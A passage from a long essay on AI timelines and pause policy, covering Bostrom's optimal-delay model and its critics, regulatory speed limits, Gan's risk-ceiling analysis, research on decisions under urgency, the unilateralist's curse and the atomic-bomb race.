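For example, if the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p*\* is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The table gives the best wait in years for other combinations.

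| Risk of launching today | Risk falls by 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

If research makes very little progress, waiting often isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it makes very fast progress, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace.

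In this model, a short forecast of when AI will arrive is a reason for delay and a long one is a reason for speed, because the 9.4 years run from today whether or not anyone can build the AI yet. If it is ready in two years, people should hold it back for another 7.4. If it isn't ready for 12 years, they should launch it as soon as it is ready, and they will wish they had developed it faster, because people keep dying at the ordinary rate in the meantime.

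Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences, since many people care less about benefits in the distant future. Discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the wait in the example from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the extra centuries count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. The wait never falls below about 3.6 years, however good that life is, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

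People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even though it wouldn't change their life expectancy. Bostrom finds that allowing for this makes the optimal delays longer but doesn't radically change the overall results.

### Fast development and a short pause

The least realistic part of this model is its assumption that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it before releasing it and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore assumes a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and then very slow progress.

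A month of delay is then worth most just after people have built AGI. Bostrom summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause once people have AGI lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, people should even speed up development to reach this productive period sooner.

The advice to hurry depends on his assumption that there will be a burst of safety progress. Karnofsky's experience gives that assumption some support, since stronger systems made useful experiments possible, but it doesn't show how large the burst would be or whether it would arrive in time.

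When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan no longer has a fixed launch date. People launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. His tests are crude. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90%, so the tests can identify a terrible system but not a moderately dangerous one. They are also useless if the people in charge have already decided to launch.

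Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Developers may move their work to secret or military projects. Computer hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly afterwards. A temporary pause may become permanent, because whoever is in charge can always find a reason to wait a little longer.

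He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its own lead, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says today's leads last only a few months. That is enough for the shortest pauses in his model, but a pause of two or three years would need an agreement with competitors, or governments that could stop them.

### What the surgery comparison leaves out

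Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticizes Bostrom's assumptions in *Full speed ahead!*. He finds it striking that Bostrom considers only people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many others to care about the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent those lives.

Bostrom left the question of future generations for later work. In reply to other critics, he said he doesn't think the person-affecting view is right all things considered, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth examining separately. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people not yet conceived. His critics answered that governments still plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring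 whether there are any.

To gauge the effect of concern for future generations, one reader of the paper suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, even this modest concern roughly doubles the best wait, from 9.4 years to about 19.6, and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Haggstrom also doubts that living people want what the model maximises. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, but Bostrom's paper offers little evidence against it. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people value extra years, but it also suggests that people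 are reluctant to gamble the life they have.

Bostrom thinks people's concern for others roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. This argument covers concern for living relatives, but not the wish that humanity should continue, which he agrees many people have. His model also treats death as the worst outcome, though life under a permanent tyranny could be worse.

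The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A surgeon asks the patient first, but a company that launched superintelligence would affect everyone, whether or not they had agreed. Haggstrom accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

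Relying on averages makes this problem worse. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also represent the share of people the launch is expected to kill. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% 1,400 years each would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 56, so it would pass his simplest test, though nobody would call surgery with that result successful. Sick and elderly people don't consent to a delay either, and Bostrom argues that they generally have the most to gain from an early launch. But their situation is a reason to ask everyone concerned, and it doesn't give any company the right to decide for them.

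Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It does show that people would die because of a delay, and those who call for a long pause should count these deaths. The 97% figure is much less useful in practice, because it depends on leaving out most of what his critics care about.

### A speed limit that can change

Bostrom mostly models what would be best if one decision-maker controlled the timing. In practice, private companies control much of it, and they may know more about their technology than the government does while bearing only part of the harm. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works well under these conditions.

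Their model combines learning from wider use of a technology, as in Gans's model, with learning as time passes, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's. They call these learning by doing and learning by waiting. Learning by doing is risky because nobody in the model can scale the technology back, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps how far a company may have scaled up the technology, and it sets later caps based on what it has learned. A company pays nothing to scale up as far as the cap, and it can always go more slowly.

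Suppose that scaling up would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. The company would get the same gain but bear only 6 of the loss. Society should hold back if the chance of danger is above 25%, but the company will hold back only if it is above 62.5%. So if the company chooses to stay below the cap, its evidence of danger must be more than strong enough for society to want to hold back too. The regulator can safely let the company go slower and only has to stop it from going too fast.

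Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule offers a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule could do better than the regulator choosing the pace itself. The speed limit guarantees at least that outcome, because the cap follows the regulator's own best path and a company will go slower only when society would benefit on average. They also show that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

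"Worst case" here refers to what the company might know or want, so the technology could still cause a disaster. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, it will set the cap too high, and a company that makes the same mistake will go right up to the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

### Promising both safety and speed

A government that slows its own companies may worry that a foreign rival will overtake them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines whether such a government can limit both the danger and the delay, as proposals by the AI Futures Project and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would require. The risk ceiling limits the risk of catastrophe in any month, as people in Karnofsky's caution frame want, and the deadline limits how late any stage of development may arrive,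 as people in the competition frame want.

Gan models the period between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A rival would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, so development can take at most 30 months. Without any safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, and researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

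If a company gave all its computing power to safety research in this scenario, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them together about 17 months. The work would fit into 30 months if research went at 57% or more of the assumed speed (17.2 ÷ 30). If it went any slower, no plan could keep both promises, and the government would have to accept either more danger or more delay.

Even if research went at 57% of the assumed speed, the company would have no computing power left to develop the AI. Gan therefore proposes that it spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original 18-month development programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest continues to go to safety research. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if research goes at 69% of the assumed speed or faster.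 Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work between 57% and 69%.

At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and at the assumed speed it leaves 2%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. But customers receive no AI services for 30 months. They lose all of the services' value over the first two years but only 13% over five years, because most of the value comes later, when the AI is much better. If the government could be sure that research would go at the assumed speed, the company could spend only 7.5 months on safety at the start and keep serving customers after that. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, with an 8% chance of catastrophe.

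These results depend on judgements. The 18 months, the 12-month lead and the 75% chance of catastrophe all come from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured the speed of safety research. Gan inferred it from the project's estimate that having outside experts assess the risk, with a government limit on it, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He treated that policy as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive research would have to be to have the same effect. He also chose illustrative figures for other inputs, such as computing power that doubles every six months.

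Other forecasters give much lower risks than 75%. Gan reports that using a lower figure doesn't change the 57% and 69% thresholds, but this is because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final system would be only about 12 times too dangerous. Research would then need to go at at least 35% of the assumed speed for the promises to be possible.

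If the final stage took six months at full speed and nothing else changed, the company would have 18 months in total, and the 57% threshold would rise to about 95%. A forecast of a sudden final stage is therefore a strong reason to do safety research beforehand. Such a forecast also makes it harder for a government to promise that it can limit both the danger and the delay.

A monthly ceiling on risk can sound safer than it is, because thirty months spent exactly at the limit would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The total risk in Gan's plan is much lower because the monthly risk stays far below the ceiling until near the end. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk, because the company would spend longer running each dangerous system. In one version of the scenario, limiting the computing power for development would raise the chance of catastrophe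 by 5.4 percentage points.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. On Gan's main assumptions, a 12-month pause does the most good at the start of the 18 months, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If stronger AI makes safety research up to three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later, the best pause starts after about nine months. That pause still leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly better than the 30% from pausing at the start. A pause that began in the final five weeks would increase the risk.

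Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about when the AI is dangerous. In Bostrom's models the catastrophe comes when people launch the AI, so keeping a finished system in the laboratory does little harm beyond the ordinary deaths that continue in the meantime. In Gan's scenario a system is dangerous whenever the company runs it. If the company rushed to the end of the 18 months and only then paused, it would face a more than 40% chance of catastrophe in the first month of the pause.

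## What urgency does to judgement

The calculations about when to act or pause assume that the person making them can think clearly. A forecast of imminent change may make that harder, because people who feel rushed sometimes choose and reason differently. Psychologists have tested this mostly with tasks that last a few minutes, and several well-known results have held up poorly when other researchers repeated the experiments.

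### Tasks that are about to expire

People sometimes pick a worse task because it will soon be gone. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu et al., 2018) reports five experiments on this. The marketing newsletter Why We Buy describes one in which people chose between two identical tasks, one rewarded with five chocolates and the other with three. When neither task had a deadline, 13.3% chose the three-chocolate task. That rose to 31.3% when the three-chocolate task was available for only ten minutes and the other for 24 hours.

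The short window therefore changed the choice of about 18 in every 100 people, who each got two fewer chocolates as a result. More than two-thirds still chose the task with the larger reward.

People can have good reasons to do the urgent thing first. It may be easier, or they may plan to do the important thing afterwards. Ercolano (2018) reports in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* that the tendency to put urgent tasks first didn't depend on such reasons, and that it appeared even when people had more than enough time to finish. It was stronger in people who thought of themselves as busy, and weaker when the experimenters reminded people of the payoffs just as they chose.

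That suggests a simple precaution for someone who expects AI to change everything soon and spends each morning replying to the latest news about it. Before replying, they could write down what the reply would achieve and what an hour on their main project would achieve. Independent replications of the effect are hard to find, so the precaution may not help much.

Long deadlines also cause trouble. Zhu (2019), in *The Mere Deadline Effect*, found that people given longer to reach a goal assume it is harder, even when the deadline's length has nothing to do with the difficulty. Ercolano reports that in experiments about planning for retirement or organising a party, people with longer deadlines also committed more time and money. They may then put the task off or give up because it looks too expensive. The effect was weaker for clearly defined tasks and for people with experience of the work.

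A forecast of AI in 2050 could discourage people from preparing, simply because the date makes the problem sound very hard. But if the problem really is hard, the extra time and money might be welcome.

Busy people also seem to recover better from a missed deadline. Wilcox, Laran and colleagues (2016) found that busy people were more motivated to finish the late task and took less time over it. They tended to feel that they were using their time well, so missing the deadline felt less like failure.

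### Deciding against the clock

*A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance* combines 827 results from 125 publications. On average, time pressure slightly harmed performance. On tasks of perception and thought, it made people faster but less accurate. A deadline may therefore help a clerk get through a pile of routine forms but make a doctor more likely to misread a difficult scan.

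Stress may affect judgement less than people suppose, as long as they have time to think. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* describes experiments in which 42 people experienced the kind of stress that comes before a job interview. The stress had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions until the researchers added time pressure. With so few participants, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

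The evidence leans slightly towards hurried people taking fewer risks. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four decades of research. Time pressure made people less willing to take risks in 61.5% of the results and more willing in 38.5%. People were more cautious when they had read about a risk instead of experiencing it, when the choice was about losses, and when the time limit was vague. All of these conditions apply to a possible AI catastrophe. But people who adopt Karnofsky's competition frame may see hurrying as the cautious choice.

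Hurry can also give more power to whoever drafts the proposal. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) examined defaults, the options that take effect unless people choose something else. In four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, having less time to decide strengthened the effect of defaults that committed people to act. A parliament with one evening to consider an emergency bill might similarly pass most of what is already in it, though the experiments did not involve voting on laws.

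A 2012 finding that people cooperated more in a game with money when they had to decide quickly has held up poorly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* describes a later attempt by many laboratories to repeat it, in which about 65% of participants failed to keep to the time limits. The result depended on whether the researchers counted those people. Leaving them out could bias the result, because people who answer in time may differ from the others in more than speed.

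Researchers reported in 2012 that time pressure makes people cheat, based on two studies of 72 people each. *Does Honesty Require Time?* describes a different team's repeat of one of those studies with 428 people, which found no such effect. The new data were about 16 times more likely if time pressure made no difference than if it did, although the procedure differed from the original in one important way.

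### Settling on an answer too soon

Urgency might also make people stop looking for answers. In *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster described a need for closure, the desire for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. They argued that it makes people "seize" on early information and then "freeze", holding on to their conclusion. Time pressure is one of the things that increase this need.

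In some experiments, people read a description of a person and then judged him. Those under time pressure gave more weight to whatever they had read first. The effect shrank when people expected to justify their judgement to others, which is a reason to make officials explain urgent decisions in public. But most of these were small laboratory studies done before psychologists routinely registered their plans in advance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

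The description fits someone well if they adopt a 2027 forecast because it was the first one they read, and then treat every news story as confirmation. It also fits someone who decided in 2015 that AI was all hype.

Scarcity researchers make a related claim about attention. In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012), Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir gave people large or small allowances of turns or time in games. Players with small allowances focused hard on the current round and borrowed too much from later ones, which left them worse off. In another game, having few guesses also seemed to tire players mentally.

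When outside researchers repeated that last experiment with many more people, they did not find the mental fatigue. Shah and his colleagues then repeated all their own studies and again found the borrowing but not the fatigue. In 2021 a different team repeated twenty published studies of scarcity by various researchers and did not reproduce most of the results. The finding about borrowing is therefore the safest to use, and Asayama and colleagues relied on it when they warned that politicians would borrow time to meet climate deadlines.

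### From ten minutes to ten years

None of these experiments lasted nearly as long as an AI timeline. At the short extreme, Poth (2021), in *Urgency forces stimulus-driven action by overcoming cognitive control*, studied responses that people had to make within about a second. Other researchers had found that, for a brief period before an urgent response, people could not help looking at something that suddenly appeared, even when they were trying to look away. Such split-second reactions provide very little evidence about a decision like whether to change careers.

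The evidence on rushed thinking applies only where people have to think fast. Someone who expects transformative AI in five years can spend a month deciding what to do about it and still have 98% of the time left. They can take advice, sleep on it and change their mind. The forecast doesn't require them to decide in an afternoon. If they do, it is because a grant closes tonight or because they feel they should hurry.

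The preference for expiring tasks might carry over more easily, because it appeared even when people had plenty of time. Over several years it could do more harm than in the laboratory, since a person might put off important work every week. It could equally do less, because people eventually notice that the important work isn't getting done. A ten-minute experiment can't show which is more likely.

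### One mistake among five judges

Urgency can do more damage when several people are each able to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether an action is a good idea. If any one of them can go ahead, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea, Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who wanted something to hunt.

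Suppose five laboratories have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each laboratory's estimate is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory publishes if its estimate comes out above zero, so it makes a mistake only when its error is greater than +1. That happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* laboratories makes this mistake is

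1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*.

With five laboratories, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 58%. If haste doubles the standard deviation to 2, each laboratory goes wrong 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one does rises to 84%.

| Who decides | Chance of publishing by mistake: careful judges | Hasty judges |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 16% | 31% |
| Any of two | 29% | 52% |
| Any of five | 58% | 84% |
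| Any of ten | 82% | 98% |
| Majority vote of five | 3% | 17% |

The doubling is only an illustration and may be far too large, because time pressure harms performance just slightly on average. The table's figures also depend on the laboratories erring independently. If all five relied on the same mistaken report, adding laboratories would increase the danger less, but a vote would also provide less protection.

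Voting helps a great deal here. Five hasty laboratories that vote go wrong about as often as one careful laboratory deciding alone. But someone has to organise the vote, and the laboratories may first have to find one another. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause some genetic research until they could discuss its safety, which they did in February 1975.

Whether a vote is worth the wait depends on how much value the delay destroys. Suppose a discovery is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If any of five careful laboratories can publish on its own, a good discovery is almost always published, but so is a bad one 58% of the time, and the average result is about 0.21. With a vote, the average is about 0.47. So the vote is better unless waiting destroys more than about 53% of a good discovery's benefit. If the five laboratories would be hasty when acting alone, but waiting lets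 them all judge carefully, that limit rises to about 81%.

A warning about a fire that is already burning could easily fail this test, because it would be worthless by the time the votes were counted. But few plans for the next decade of AI would lose half their value in a month.

Some remedies don't require people to meet. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would help, because the group would then be no more likely to go wrong than one person. More practically, each person can require a higher estimated value before acting alone. In one version of their model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, someone who shares the power to act with one other person should act only if they estimate the action's value at 0.54 or more. With four people, the threshold is 1.

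With that threshold, four careful people would take an action worth −1 only 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each acted on any positive estimate. But they would also all hold back from a good action, worth +0.5, about 23% of the time. A person also has to guess how many others could act, which is hard if everyone is keeping quiet about the same discovery.

The same mathematics applies to blocking an action. Suppose five AI companies are considering a pause that would be worth +1 and that requires all of them to agree. If they judge as the careful laboratories do, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. Hasty judgement would raise that to 84%. So haste could increase both the chance that somebody launches a dangerous system and the chance that a useful pause fails.

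### Whether people really act alone too often

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own advice, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the war in Vietnam was going, and most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good.

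*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up the historical objection and defends acting alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse doesn't affect everyone who can act alone. People who allow for it, as they would by applying the threshold, can avoid much of the harm.

Experiments suggest that many people don't allow enough for the chance that others know more than they do. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered imaginary cases, and members of the public played games with money. People often went ahead when an action looked only slightly better than the alternative.

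However, they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes held them back from actions that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger. Fear of responsibility did more to prevent rash action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, as may be true of the heads of the leading AI companies. Urgency could weaken that restraint if it makes each of them think someone else will act anyway.

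### What happens when the date passes

Many people believe that a failed prediction makes believers more fervent. The idea owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

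Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Martin then announced that the group had spread so much light that the world had been spared. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity began to seek it and tried to win converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this story with newly opened archives and reached a very different conclusion. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. It had sent out announcements, published in magazines and planned a book, and Martin had quarrelled with the local police over her work with high-school students. The group broke up soon after the predicted date. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically,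 and she never defended the prediction in her many later writings.

The researchers had also interfered. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message saying the flood had been cancelled only after he came back and declared that his doubts had gone. Another observer faked messages from aliens. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025), the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

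Kelly accuses the psychologists of deliberately misleading their readers. Aaron Gulyas, a historian who studies UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly concentrates too narrowly on recruitment, since Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. Gulyas also thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance can hold despite the flaws in this study.

The claim about recruitment has little support elsewhere. Kelly cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group that expected an apocalypse and did not start recruiting when none came. In a 1983 study of a Baha'i group, a failed prediction reduced the group's size, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed recruitment. Kelly adds that scholars may overestimate how many groups survive, because the ones that collapse are harder to find and study.

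This gives some support to the critics who fear that missed deadlines damage a movement's credibility. The comparison with AI is limited, because Martin relied on messages from aliens, while forecasters such as Kokotajlo revise their dates as evidence comes in.

The sacrifices people make before the date may matter more. Charles Laughead, one of Martin's closest followers, lost his job as a university doctor shortly before the flood was due, because he had promoted the prophecy to students. When the saucers didn't come, he told Riecken that he had given up nearly everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken had begged him for reassurance, so the speech is poor evidence of what Laughead would have said on his own. But the danger he described is real. People who give something up because of a forecast, such as by selling their house, have one more reason to believe it.

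### Living with a short timeline

In "Here's the exit" (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the writer Valentine argued that much of the alarm about AI among the forum's readers had little to do with AI. He thought some people carried an older fear and used thoughts of doom to avoid feeling it directly. As a test, he suggested that if your body is reacting as it would to an emergency, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you aren't seeing your situation accurately. He advised such people to step away and recover before deciding whether to work on AI.

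The test is useful because a racing heart can help someone escape a charging dog but doesn't help them plan research. It is too strict as a test of accuracy, though, because someone waiting a week for biopsy results may be both frightened and well informed. Valentine was also diagnosing strangers from his own experience, so his essay can't show how common the problem is. Even if he was right about where their fear came from, that wouldn't make AI any less dangerous.

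People with short timelines may also overwork, and a calculation like the one Ord did for his next book can help show whether they get more done that way. Suppose someone works 50% more than usual for three years and then burns out completely. They have done four and a half years' work, so a colleague who keeps to a normal pace will overtake them after four and a half years. On Ord's timeline, there is at least an 80% chance that transformative AI will take longer than that. On Kokotajlo's timeline, which has a median of 2030, the person who burns out is more likely to have done more by the time Kokotajlo's milestone arrives. But the calculation leaves out the illness itself and the chance that the most important decisions will come when that person can no longer work.

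### Small steps, and when they are too slow

Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor who taught the public about global statistics, thought people were far too easily rushed. *The Urgency Instinct*, from Gapminder, the foundation he helped to start, gives his advice for decisions that feel urgent, which is to take a breath and ask for more time and information, because "it's rarely now or never". He recommended insisting on relevant, accurate data and a full range of scenarios, and asking how often similar predictions have been right. He also advised people to be wary of drastic action and to prefer practical steps they can test one at a time.

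Rosling learned this in Mozambique in 1981, while investigating an unknown paralysing disease. In his book *Factfulness*, he recalls fearing that it might be infectious. The mayor of Nacala asked whether to block the road, Rosling agreed that something had to be done, and soldiers stopped the buses. A group of women and children who could no longer reach the market by road went by sea and drowned. The disease turned out to come from badly prepared cassava and wasn't infectious.

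Much of Rosling's advice amounts to preparing rather than committing. It works well if people can see the result of each step before they have to take the next, and if the danger doesn't grow much while they wait.

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 did not meet the second condition. Rosling admits in the same book that he was slow to see how serious the epidemic was, because he had expected it to end as earlier outbreaks had. Then he saw that cases were doubling about every three weeks. At that rate, health workers who spent nine weeks testing a small measure would face eight times as many new cases when they finished. Even a measure that halved the number of cases would leave them with four times as many as when they began.

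Rosling went to Liberia to help and worked on the data there. The case counts showed how fast the response had to be, so his advice to insist on data was still sound even though his advice to take small steps was not. People who worry about AI have no such agreed count. They can measure how quickly the systems improve, but they don't agree on how to measure danger from that, so they can't easily tell whether small steps are keeping up with it.

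## Races against a feared rival: the atomic bomb and the missile gap

A government that fears a rival's secret weapon often has no equivalent of the case counts that health workers had for Ebola. American officials twice had to decide how fast to arm without such data. From 1939 they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and from 1957 that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles faster than the United States. Both fears fit Karnofsky's competition frame. Both times the rival turned out to be far behind, and the Americans kept building after they found out.

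### A cautious letter about uranium

On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt after consulting two fellow physicists, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner. Its wording is more careful than its present reputation as an alarm suggests. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) thought it almost certain that physicists would soon achieve a chain reaction in uranium, but only "conceivable – though much less certain" that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. He wrote that a bomb carried into a port by ship might destroy the port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft.

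Einstein had little evidence about Germany when he wrote to Roosevelt in 1939. He wrote that the Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines they had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments.

Einstein's requests were small too. He wanted one trusted person to keep the government in touch with the physicists, look for a supply of uranium ore and help find money for experiments, from private donors if necessary. Roosevelt received the letter in October, after war had broken out, and set up a small committee. This was preparation in the sense used earlier. If the research had failed, the United States would have been left with some spare uranium and a few university experiments.

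Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt the "one great mistake" of his life (Letters of Note, *Einstein's one great mistake*, 2009). That judgment is too harsh, given what he knew in 1939. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German government had started a formal uranium programme in April 1939 (Quinn, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, 2014).

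### A forecast of German bombs in 1943

The historian Alex Wellerstein, who has traced what the Allies knew about the German project and when, thinks American fear peaked in mid-1942. The Americans were then moving from research on the bomb to trying to build it. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due.

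Compton had no intelligence about Germany. He assumed German scientists were as good as his own and might have started earlier. The forecast also supported his request to speed up the American programme, though Wellerstein believes the fear was genuine.

Compton was right about what the Germans knew. They had seen the same possibilities at about the same time, but they judged that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany could not manage, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept to a modest research programme. Compton had worked out what a capable rival could do, but he had no way of finding out about Germany's decision.

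The case for going ahead was still strong. Until 1942 the United States and Germany were in similar positions, and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. Waiting for better information made little sense when hardly anyone was collecting it. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) describes how American scientists improvised an intelligence effort in 1942 and learned almost nothing they could use. The town in the dam example could commission a survey, but Roosevelt's advisers had no equivalent until 1943, when the government put General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, in charge of atomic intelligence too.

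### What the Allies learned, and when

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily account for the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the large factories a bomb would require. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not accept this as final while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. Preston (2017) attributes the scale of the Allied effort to this mixture of uncertainty and fear of the worst case.

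Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of them that it *had been* in a serious race. Wellerstein points out that by then Stimson was using the German threat to justify what the project had already done.

The clearest evidence came from the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies and searched captured laboratories. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Years later he called this evidence "irrefutable", but at the time he was unsure until further searches confirmed it. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

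Groves was right that failing to find a bomb project doesn't prove there isn't one. How reassuring a failed search is depends on how likely it was to find a project if one existed. Suppose an officer starts with even odds that Germany has a full-scale project. If the search would find such a project only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 44%. If it would find one 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%.

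By 1944 the Allies were probably closer to the second case. They knew from their own project how enormous the factories had to be, and Wellerstein notes that this made them increasingly unlikely to miss a German equivalent. Even a 5% chance of a Nazi bomb over London might have justified carrying on, but that argument no longer applied after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test.

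### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, had persuaded himself that the Allies needed it only to deter Germany from using one. Miller (2005), in *Leaving Manhatten Project*, quotes him as saying that he never envisaged using it, "not even against the Germans". Rotblat concluded from the Americans' slow progress that Germany was unlikely to build a bomb first. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to leave Los Alamos.

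He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, the only scientist to leave for this reason. His colleagues could not consider his argument, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos made him promise not to discuss it. The official story was that he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

*Rotblat Account* gives the reasons Rotblat heard from scientists who stayed on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project were content to let someone else decide how to use what they made. These are one man's recollections, published four decades later, and he could not have canvassed thousands of colleagues, but they are consistent with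 the fact that almost nobody left.

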